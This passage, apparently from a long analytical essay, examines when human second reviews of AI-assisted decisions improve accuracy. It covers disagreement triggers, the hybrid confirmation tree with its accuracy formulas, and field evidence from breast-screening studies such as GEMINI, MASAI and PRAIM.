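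A reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to r, since triggers tend to select difficult cases. The value of f also depends on the trigger and on the AI's accuracy. When the AI is much less accurate than the user, most disagreements between them are false alarms, and reviewing them achieves little.

Sending every case where the AI and the human disagree to a second person can produce many reviews and few corrections. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) gives an extreme example from an American hospital. An AI tool's output had at least one difference from specialist radiologists' reports on 546 of 650 chest scans (84%). An experienced radiologist reviewed those 546 scans and agreed with the original report on all but two.

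The definition of disagreement was partly responsible, because it included differences in the number, size or location of lung nodules (small spots that are occasionally cancerous). For 206 of the scans, the readings differed only in details that would not have affected care. The reviewer could also see the original report, which may have made agreement more likely.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a large English trial, had a higher yield. It studied 93,326 chest X-rays at five hospital trusts. The AI and the written report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 of them (30.3%). Reviewers checked every disagreement about a potentially serious finding but only some of the others, so selection for review depended on both disagreement and risk.

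They reviewed 26,505 X-rays and recommended some action on 4,994, or 18.8%. The trial's abstract gives 6,750, but that seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Most of the recommendations (3,077) were for a family doctor to follow up an incidental finding, while 672 were for suspected lung cancer. These figures do not show how many reports were wrong. Woznitza and colleagues say they know of only a few definite errors by the people who wrote the reports, who could see the AI's output.

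A reviewer can also advise the user instead of deciding for them. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI. In two experiments with a total of 944 people, some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. The second opinion reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether participants were told it came from another person or another AI. In the first experiment, it also made people slower without significantly changing their accuracy. Many second opinions disagreed with the AI when it was right, which gave people a reason to reject correct advice.

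In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request a second opinion, a form of "unsure" trigger. Among those who asked at least once, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison that includes everyone who had the option.

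### Catching errors that the user and the AI share

A large share of errors can be ones that the reader and the AI both make. In the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, 86 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer had X-rays that the original reader had reported as normal. The AI had marked something abnormal on 53 of these X-rays and nothing on the other 33. Sending cases to a second person only when the reader and the AI disagreed would have missed those 33, although some of the X-rays may not have shown any visible cancer.

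Reviewing every case on which the user and the AI agree is not a good solution. In the 1,000-case example from the discussion of reliance, they agree on 660 cases and are right on 560 of them, or 85%. A second reviewer who is about as good as the user would be right on roughly 480 of the 660, or 73%. Replacing the existing answers with that reviewer's would fix some shared errors but leave about 80 fewer correct answers overall. A trigger for review helps only if it selects cases where agreement is much less reliable than usual.

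Low confidence can identify cases for a second person to review, but it misses most errors. In *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* (Evans, Kimani and colleagues, 2024), 16 pathologists made 16,187 diagnoses without AI and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In 765 diagnoses, just under 5%, the pathologist differed from the agreed correct diagnosis in a way likely to change the patient's treatment.

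Pathologists gave only 35 diagnoses a confidence rating of 3 or below. About 15 of these contained an important error, so a second review of them would probably have been worthwhile, but it would have caught only 2% of the 765 important errors. The pathologists gave the highest rating, 7, to 514 of the diagnoses with important errors, so even reviewing every diagnosis rated below 7 would have missed two-thirds of the errors.

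An AI's confidence may not be enough to decide which cases need a second person either. Shi and colleagues tested rules that used confidence to choose between a human's answer and a model's answer to the same question. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the human or the model alone, whichever was better. These rules chose between existing answers and did not call in a reviewer, but a rule that sends "unsure" cases to a reviewer also has to identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

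Another approach is to predict which patients doctors would disagree about. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) describes a program that learns this from cases that several doctors have labelled. Predicting disagreement directly worked better than first predicting the diagnosis and then calculating how uncertain that prediction was. Such a program could flag a difficult case even when the user and the AI are both confident. However, the reviewer may also get these cases wrong, since doctors tend to disagree about them.

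A clinic could also choose the reviewer to suit the case. *Doubting AI Predictions* (2022) proposes asking whichever expert is most likely to disagree with the AI, based on how each expert has judged earlier cases. The researchers tested this on 98 cases that several physicians had assessed. They measured how often the method found a dissenter when there was one, which does not show that the dissenter was right. If the AI is usually correct, always asking the expert most likely to disagree could produce many wrong corrections.

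A rule can send high-risk cases to a second person even when nobody has noticed any doubt. For example, a screening programme could send every scan of a woman with a strong family history of breast cancer to a second radiologist, whatever the first radiologist and the AI decide. This rule is easy to apply and can catch errors that the first radiologist and the AI both make confidently. But their decisions aren't necessarily unreliable just because a case is high-risk, so the second radiologist still has to be more accurate than they are on those cases. If a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary recall, the programme might accept lower overall accuracy to miss fewer cancers.

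### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree turns a disagreement trigger into a complete way of making decisions. Andersen, Analytis and colleagues proposed it in *Confirmation trees* (2023) and tested it on skin lesions. It works as follows:

1. The user and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person answers, and that person's answer is final.

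At least one person therefore supports every final decision. The user never sees the AI's advice, so there are no switches.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out the tree's accuracy for questions with two possible answers. Let h be the accuracy of both the user and the reviewer, and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

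- The user and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The user is right, the AI is wrong and the reviewer is right, with probability h(1 − a)h.
- The user is wrong, the AI is right and the reviewer is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

Adding these gives:

accuracy = 2ha + h² − 2h²a

The share of cases that need a reviewer is the chance that exactly one of the user and the AI is right:

share reviewed = h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)

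Suppose radiologists are right on 80% of cases and the AI on 85%. Out of 1,000 cases, the user and the AI are both right on 680 and both wrong on 30. They disagree on the other 290, and the reviewer is right on 80% of those, or 232. The tree therefore gets 680 + 232 = 912 cases right, or 91.2%. A majority vote of three radiologists would reach 89.6%. It would also need an average of 2.32 people per case, compared with 1.29 for the tree, even if the third radiologist voted only when the first two disagreed.

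This does not mean that adding people always improves on the AI. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both people oppose it. That helps when both people are right and the AI is wrong, and hurts when both are wrong and the AI is right. The tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if:

h²(1 − a) > (1 − h)²a

Solving for a gives:

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

With h = 0.80, the limit is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If the AI is more accurate than that, two radiologists who agree against it are more likely to be wrong than right. For radiologists who are 90% accurate, the limit is about 99%.

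When some errors are worse than others, a programme can also adjust the tree by changing how readily the AI recommends recall. If the AI recommended recall on every scan, one radiologist choosing recall would be enough to recall the woman, and if it never did, both radiologists would have to choose it. Settings between these extremes let a programme trade missed cancers against unnecessary recalls without changing how its radiologists work.

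### How shared mistakes weaken the tree

These calculations assume that when one party gets a case wrong, another is no more likely to get it wrong too. But real cases differ in difficulty, so parties tend to get the same ones wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of people were wrong on 37.5% of questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

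*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. The researchers prompted the models to predict and correct human errors, reason in a contrarian way or use different information, but none of these strategies reliably removed the correlation.

Berger and colleagues model shared mistakes by assuming that the AI and the reviewer sometimes copy the user's answer and otherwise answer independently. The copying stands for whatever makes two parties err on the same cases, so it need not be literal. They measure the resulting link between answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two parties agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

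The table applies this model to the radiologists with 80% accuracy and the AI with 85%. For illustration, I set kappa to 0.5 where the user and the reviewer are linked, and to 0.4 where the user and the AI are linked.

| Linked errors | User and AI both wrong | Cases reviewed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 29.0% | 91.2% |
| User and AI | 8.8% | 17.4% | 87.7% |
| User and reviewer | 3.0% | 29.0% | 85.6% |
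| User and AI, user and reviewer | 8.8% | 17.4% | 83.9% |

When the user and the AI make the same mistakes, fewer errors lead to a disagreement, so fewer reach the reviewer. The right cases still reach the reviewer when it is the user and the reviewer who make the same mistakes, but the reviewer often repeats the user's error. When both kinds of overlap are present, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone.

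Results from real decisions fit the less favourable rows. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applied the method to six datasets on skin cancer, fake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. In all six, the method was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. In five of the six, people's answers were more closely related to each other than to the AI's answers.

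A clinic that cares only about average accuracy might therefore prefer the AI alone in such cases. The tree is more useful where a person has to approve each decision, because the practical choice is then between people working unaided and people with AI advice.

### Testing the tree against AI advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on the same ten datasets that supplied the averages for the 1,000-case example. The datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists and endoscopists made some of these decisions, and others came from people judging videos, news headlines, online reviews or the chance that an offender would be rearrested.

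The researchers used existing answers rather than running a new trial. For each case, they took every possible pair of people who had answered without AI, treating one as the user and the other as the reviewer. They applied the tree to these answers and compared its accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The gain was less certain within individual datasets, and the interval included zero in four of them. The share of cases that needed a reviewer ranged from 20% for experienced endoscopists to 49% for people trying to spot fake hotel reviews.

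Four of the datasets also included people who had received explanations from the AI, under 16 conditions in total. Berger and colleagues report that the tree was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. They appear to have counted the tree as more accurate whenever its gain was more likely than not to exceed one percentage point, which is a lenient standard.

The evidence that the tree beats explained advice is much weaker than its 11 wins out of 16 suggest. Only four of those wins had a 95% interval that excluded zero. In three of the four, users saw an explanation without the AI's answer, so they had less information than the tree used. In the fourth, dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, and the interval ran from 0.5 to 4.7 points.

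Four conditions used Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations. The tree did better in three and about equally well in the fourth, but every interval included zero.

All three losses came from the hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time on this task, about the same as chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A reviewer who is guessing cannot settle a disagreement, but a user who sees the AI's answer can follow it. The largest loss, 6.0 points, was against people who had been told how accurate the AI was.

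The reviewer's skill also mattered in datasets where the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. For a user in the lowest third, the tree with a reviewer from the highest third was 17 points more accurate than AI advice. For a user in the highest third, the gain was 5.6 points. With a reviewer from the lowest third, users at every level did 1 to 3.3 points worse than with AI advice.

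This supports sending disagreements to senior staff, who would see only a minority of cases. But the researchers seem to have ranked people on the same answers they then used in the tree. Someone who was lucky on those cases would count as a strong reviewer, so the true differences are probably smaller.

The people in these datasets gave ordinary answers, without knowing that their answers would be used as second reviews to settle disagreements. A radiologist who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree may look harder, or may defer to one of them, so the gains at a real clinic could be larger or smaller.

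### Reviewing switches or refusals

The same study allows a comparison of reviews of switches with reviews of refusals. When the user and the AI disagreed, the reviewer was right in 71% of cases where the AI was right and 47% of cases where it was wrong. For users who saw the AI's advice, the figures were 34% and 80%.

Reviewers were not much better than users at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Without seeing the AI's answer, they agreed with it in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. That gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for users. The main difference was in response bias (c), which was about -0.31 for reviewers and 0.63 for users. Reviewers improved accuracy mostly because they had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI more often.

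In the 1,000-case example, the user switches to the AI's answer in 97 of the 340 disagreements and keeps their own in the other 243. The table shows what would happen if a reviewer's answer replaced the user's final decision.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Right before review | Right after review | Change | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | – | 73.5% |
| Switches | 97 | 71 | 63 | -8 | 72.7% |
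| Refusals | 243 | 104 | 148 | +44 | 77.9% |
| All disagreements | 340 | 175 | 210 | +35 | 77.0% |

For switches, the reviewer is right on 71% of the 71 cases where the AI is right and 47% of the 26 where it is wrong, or about 63 of the 97. The reviewer corrects about 12 bad switches but reverses about 21 good ones. At the same rates, the reviewer is right on about 148 of the 243 refusals, where the AI is right in 139 cases and wrong in 104.

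In this example, reviewing all disagreements gives 77.0%, the same as the AI alone. Reviewing only refusals does slightly better with 97 fewer reviews, because it leaves the switches, which are mostly correct, unchanged.

These figures are an illustration, not an experimental result. They assume that reviewers do equally well on switched and refused cases, which nobody has tested in these data. Users may switch when the AI's answer is easy to recognise as correct, and reviewers would then reverse fewer good switches. Users may also switch when a wrong answer looks convincing, and reviewers could make the same mistake.

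The break-even points depend less on that assumption. Since 71 of the 97 switches are right, a reviewer has to be right on more than 73% of them to improve accuracy. For refusals, the reviewer only has to be right on more than 43%. A user who is reluctant to change their mind tends to switch only when the advice is fairly convincing, so the switches are mostly right and the refusals include many mistakes.

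The order can reverse for users who accept advice too readily. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. As before, H and F are the shares of right and wrong opposing advice that the user follows. The reviewer's break-even accuracy on switches is:

qH / (qH + (1 − q)F)

In the experiment where GPT-5 argued for assigned answers, q was about 0.5, H was 78% and F was 63%. About 55% of switches were right, compared with 63% of refusals. A reviewer with 60% accuracy on both groups would have raised accuracy on the switches and lowered it on the refusals. A clinic therefore needs to know how its own users respond to advice before it chooses which cases trigger a second review.

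### When to review switches

A change trigger can still make sense if the reviewers are much more accurate than the users. In the 1,000-case example, a specialist who was right on 85% of the switched cases would raise the number of correct decisions among them from 71 to about 82. Reviewing refusals would probably add more, but there are two and a half times as many refusals as switches, so a clinic with little specialist time might accept the smaller gain.

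Reviewing switches can also make sense when overreliance is especially harmful. In the example, it reverses about 1.7 good switches for every bad one it corrects, so it is worthwhile if a bad switch does more than 1.7 times as much harm as reversing a good one. In breast screening, a clinic could review only the cases where a radiologist changed from "recall" to "no recall" on the AI's advice. A bad switch there could leave a cancer undetected, whereas reversing a good one would usually lead to further tests on a healthy woman.

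Finally, a clinic can review switches as an audit, without letting the reviewer's answer replace the decision. The break-even condition then doesn't apply, because the review cannot undo a good switch. An audit could reveal that users have started to follow an AI that is getting worse, as the participants in the heart-sound trial did. The clinic would need to compare the decisions with later test results where possible, since reviewers make mistakes too. It would also need to sample some refusals to find out how much good advice users reject.

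## What extra reviews have found in breast screening

Breast screening provides most of the field evidence on second review because many programmes already have two people read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, or in some programmes if either of them is suspicious, one or more further readers settle the case in what is called arbitration or a consensus meeting. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. AI could improve on this by choosing which scans get another reading.

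### Reviewing scans that two readers have cleared

A programme can let its readers finish as usual, then send a scan to further readers if the first readers did not recall the woman but the AI would have. Scans are not sent for this extra review when the readers recalled the woman and the AI would not have.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of this arrangement at a screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland. Two readers examined each of 10,889 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's output, and a third reader settled disagreements. Mia, a commercial AI program, flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) whom the readers had cleared. Two or three senior readers then met to review each of these women's scans, on which the AI had outlined suspicious areas.

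The panel recalled 55 of the 1,345 women, and 11 of those recalled had cancer. That is about 122 reviews and five recalls for each extra cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the reviews raised detection by 10.4%, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened. They also raised recalls by 11.3%.

Most reviews were quick:

| Time taken | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
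| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The timed reviews took at most about 18 hours in total, counting each at the longest time in its row. With two or three people at each review, that is 36 to 54 hours of staff time, or roughly three to five hours per extra cancer. De Vries and colleagues estimate that the reviews added 6% to the number of readings, but they count only one reviewer per case. Counting everyone on the panel would raise this to 12% to 18%.

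When the panel decided not to recall a woman, the most common reason, in 53.6% of cases, was that earlier mammograms showed no notable change in the suspicious area. In another 30.2%, the area looked benign, and in 7.0% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. De Vries and colleagues suggest that an AI that could use earlier mammograms would create less work.

Four of the 11 extra cancers had already been through arbitration, so at least one of the original readers had probably wanted to recall these women, but the arbitrator had decided against it. The AI flagged these cases for another review, and the panel had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer. Some of the gain may have come from those instructions and the panel's experience. The panel did not re-examine a comparison group of unflagged scans, so the study cannot separate these effects from the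 effect of the AI's choice of cases.

An earlier programme in Hungary used the same AI in a similar way. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports on 15,953 women at four sites during the first seven months of routine use. The AI flagged 1,186 scans (7.4%) that two radiologists had cleared. One of three experienced radiologists reviewed each flagged scan and decided alone whether to recall the woman. The reviews led to 48 recalls and found 11 cancers, or about one cancer per 108 reviews.

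In an earlier pilot with 9,112 women, all three radiologists read every flagged scan, and one of them made the final decision. Their 1,024 reviews led to 22 recalls and the detection of 13 cancers, or about 79 reviews per cancer. Three opinions may have helped, but the difference in yield is small enough to be due to chance. The pilot's researchers included staff of Kheiron, which made the AI. In GEMINI, an NHS and university team analysed the data in a workspace that Kheiron could not access.

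*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study in which cases went straight to the consensus meeting if either radiologist found them suspicious or the AI rated them high-risk. The radiologists saw the AI's results only at the meeting, after their first readings. Among 15,356 women, adding the AI raised the number of cases discussed from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. It also led to 10 more cancers being found, with about 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls for each one.

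Nine of those 10 cancers were invasive (they had grown into surrounding tissue), and all nine resembled luminal A, a type with a relatively good prognosis. The AI also missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the more aggressive triple-negative type. Finding 10 more cancers may therefore have prevented less harm than one would expect from the number alone.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so an extra review adds a second person rather than a third or fourth. According to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate*, the ASSURE study tested this on 208,891 scans by letting a specialist review those the AI flagged as suspicious. But the first radiologist also had an AI tool for detecting cancers, so comparing these scans with 370,692 read without AI does not show how much the second review contributed.

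### How the threshold sets the workload

The AI gives each scan a score, and the programme chooses the threshold above which the AI flags a scan. Screening finds cancer in only about one woman in 100, so any threshold low enough to catch most cancers will also flag many healthy women. If an AI flags 1,300 of 10,000 women (13%), at most about 100 of them have a cancer that screening would normally find.

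De Vries and colleagues calculated what would have happened with a stricter threshold. The panel would have reviewed 896 scans instead of 1,345, recalled 45 women instead of 55, and found 10 of the 11 cancers. That is about 90 reviews per cancer found, instead of 122. The lower threshold actually used added 449 reviews and 10 recalls, and found one more cancer.

The Hungarian figures show a similar pattern. With a stricter threshold, 457 reviews would have found 10 of the 11 cancers, so the remaining 729 reviews found only one. Both calculations are fairly reliable because they only remove reviews that took place. But a difference of one cancer gives only a very uncertain estimate of how many a larger programme would miss.

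A British evaluation found a much lower yield. Radiologists in Derby and Burton ran an AI in the background on 9,547 cases between December 2023 and March 2024, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. The AI would have recalled 13.6% of the women, compared with 3.2% for the human readers. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the human figure excludes cases removed in consensus discussions. Before those discussions, the unit's readers usually recall 5–5.5%.

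Staff reviewed 1,135 cases that the AI had flagged and the readers had cleared. They recalled one woman, and her tests were normal. The AI did not flag eight of the 91 cancers that the readers found, and both readers had spotted seven of those eight. The radiologists concluded that the AI was unsafe for clinical use and would create more work than it saved.

At GEMINI's rate, 1,135 reviews would have found about nine cancers, so finding none is very unlikely to be due to chance. Better initial reading doesn't obviously explain it either, because routine detection was almost the same in both places, at 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in Aberdeen and 9.5 in Derby and Burton. The AI's flags may have been worse in Derby and Burton, or the reviewers there may have been less willing to act on them. Aberdeen's panel recalled 4.1% of the women it reviewed, compared with 0.1% in Derby and Burton.

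Reviewers who dismiss almost every flag will find few extra cancers, even if some are there. Only follow-up could show whether the women whom the Derby and Burton reviewers cleared had cancer. The same uncertainty arises whenever people can overrule the AI at arbitration, as in Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study and the NHS reader study described in Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*.

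A threshold that suits one clinic may also create too much work at another, or at the same clinic later. In GEMINI, the AI would have recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. A change to the mammography machine's software may have contributed. Kheiron had recommended adjusting the AI before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's AI at 12 NHS sites, also found a shift in the data that required a new threshold.

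Updating the AI can also change the yield. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. A programme would need to check its threshold after each update.

### Asking the same radiologist to look again

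An AI can also prompt the first reader to reconsider, which takes less staff time than calling in a panel. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them.

A radiologist using the software first read the scan without the AI's marks. If they judged it unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the suggestion, so the second look came from the same radiologist rather than a second person.

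The researchers set the AI to mark about 1.5% of scans as highly suspicious, and it marked those of 3,959 women in the AI group. Radiologists saw an alert for only 2,233 of these women (0.9% of the group), presumably because they had already judged most of the other scans suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts. Of those women, 541 were later recalled and 204 had cancer. That is about 11 alerts per cancer, far fewer than the reviews per cancer in GEMINI.

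The data from Eisemann and colleagues do not establish their claim that the programme would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts. A second radiologist read every scan independently, and a case went to a consensus meeting if either reader found it suspicious. The programme might therefore have recalled some of the 204 women even if the first radiologist had ignored the alert. By contrast, the reviews in GEMINI and Hungary began only after double reading had cleared the woman.

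Comparing groups avoids this problem but has another weakness: radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Some preferred to use it for scans it had tagged as normal and read the rest in their usual software, which left more cancers in the group without AI. The researchers corrected for this imbalance by weighting the scans so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologist pairs and AI predictions.

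| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighted figures show 17.6% more cancers found with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and no significant change in recalls. The weighting is reasonable, and the result held up in several checks, but the weighting reversed the direction of the difference in recalls. A randomised trial would not have needed such a large correction. Three of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that made the AI.

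In the AI group, consensus meetings discussed 8,032 cases of the opposite disagreement, in which a radiologist was suspicious and the AI had tagged the scan as normal. These discussions led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, or about one per 400 discussions. Skipping the discussions would have saved a lot of work, but the programme would have missed those 20 cancers at that screening.

### Using AI to decide who gets a second reader

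The reviews described so far add work to double reading. Screening programmes can instead use AI to reserve the second reader for the scans most likely to need one. The main test of this approach is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with almost 106,000 women.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second radiologist could see the first's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden. All readers could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 or above, they read the scan first and then switched on marks around suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

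Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report these results:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Readers detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. Only 3,800 scans (7.2%) had a score of 10 and went to two readers. The two groups had almost the same number of false alarms, at 772 and 765.

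The interim results from Lång and colleagues suggest why concentrating the second readings worked. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, radiologists found 208 cancers in the 2,875 scans that two people read (one in 14 scans) and 36 in the 36,815 scans that one person read (about one in 1,000). These figures include cancers the first reader would have found alone. The trial compared complete procedures, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the second reader and how much from the scores and marks.

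In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

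These results are the strongest evidence that a programme with AI support can safely drop most second readings. They also suggest caution about counting extra detections as a benefit. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have caught some of the other extra cancers in time, and some might never have caused harm.

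A programme could also base the decision on how certain the AI is. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested this on old Dutch mammograms. For each scan, their AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. The AI's answer was final when it was certain, and two radiologists read the scan when it was not.

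The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the AI's average score for the most suspicious area. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, entropy is:

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 50%, and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. At 99%, for example, it is about 0.08. A scan can therefore go to the AI alone because it looks either clearly normal or clearly cancerous.

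The researchers used half of their 41,469 scans to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI was certain about 38% of scans, and radiologists would have read the remaining 62%. Recalls would have been 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.7.

However, the AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Having radiologists check the AI's recalls might be more acceptable. The AI was also more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so the saving would be smaller in a programme that screens many of them. Because the test used old scans, it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew the AI was uncertain about a case.

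GEMINI combined the two approaches in a simulation. The AI replaced the second reader when it and the first reader agreed not to recall, and the panel still reviewed scans that the AI flagged after the readers had cleared them. On the study's data, this combination still found all 11 extra cancers and cut the number of readings by 31% with one reviewer per flagged case, or by 19% with three. The readings saved would outnumber those added by the extra reviews, provided that the first readers worked just as carefully without a colleague as second reader.

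### Comparing the yields

The table covers the studies in which AI prompted an identifiable extra review. It excludes MASAI and the Dutch study because they used AI to reduce the number of readings.

| Study | Who looked again | Extra looks | Share of women | Recalls | Cancers | Looks per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | Two or three senior readers | 1,345 | 12.4% | 55 | 11 | 122 |
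| Hungary, larger pilot | Three radiologists | 1,024 | 11.2% | 22 | 13 | 79 |
| Hungary, routine use | One radiologist | 1,186 | 7.4% | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Consensus meeting | 861 | 5.6% | 149 | 10 | 86 |
| Derby and Burton | A group of readers | 1,135 | 11.9% | 1 | 0 | – |
| PRAIM | The same radiologist | 2,233 | 0.9% | 541 | 204 | 11 |

The PRAIM figure looks best partly because its threshold was much stricter and its alerts came before double reading was complete. Its 204 cancers therefore include any that the other radiologist also found. The other rows count only cancers that the usual process had missed, but an "extra look" could take one person's time or three people's.

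The number of cancers left for an extra review to find also differs between programmes. In routine use in Hungary, double reading recalled 7.7% of women and found 14.9 cancers per 1,000, while the readers in Derby and Burton recalled only 3.2%. Aberdeen invites women every three years and the Hungarian programme every two, which affects how many cancers have developed since the last scan. The four studies of completed double readings that found any extra cancers each found only 10 to 13, so their order in the table could easily change if someone repeated them.

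Even so, those four yields are far higher than one extra cancer per 2,300 ordinary second readings. This comparison is also rough, because the reviewers were often more experienced than usual and the older figure comes from research that predates modern AI. But each extra review should be more likely to find a cancer when an AI selects a small share of scans where cancers are concentrated, and these results suggest that it often is.

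### What the studies say about switches

Most of these reviews do not test a change trigger. In GEMINI and in Hungary, the AI's answer stayed hidden until double reading was complete, so the first two readers could not switch to it. A recall after the extra review overturned a decision they had already made. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the two readers saw the AI's results at a consensus meeting with a programme director. They may have changed their minds, but the results include only the meeting's joint decisions, not whether each reader switched.

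In MASAI, radiologists used the AI while making their decisions. If they had recorded a judgement before turning on the AI's marks, researchers could have seen when the marks changed it. That judgement still would not have been fully independent of the AI, because the radiologists could see its risk score from the start.

PRAIM comes closest. Its 1,077 accepted alerts are recorded switches, because the radiologist had first judged each scan unsuspicious. Radiologists switched in 48% of the cases where they saw an alert. Under the German rules, the switched cases should have gone to a consensus meeting, so the arrangement works much like a change trigger for switches towards recall. About half of the switches (541) led to a recall, and 19% (204) led to a cancer diagnosis.

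These figures do not show whether reviewing the switches improved decisions, because there was no comparison group in which a switch led straight to a recall. The meetings may have spared healthy women unnecessary tests, or cleared some women who had cancer. The data also do not show how well radiologists told good alerts from bad, because nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

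The alerts also covered only switches towards recall, not switches away from it, which are potentially more dangerous. PRAIM's "normal" tags may have caused some switches away from recall, but the tags appeared in the list of scans before radiologists started reading, so there was no initial judgement to compare with the final one.

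## How second reviewers treat AI advice

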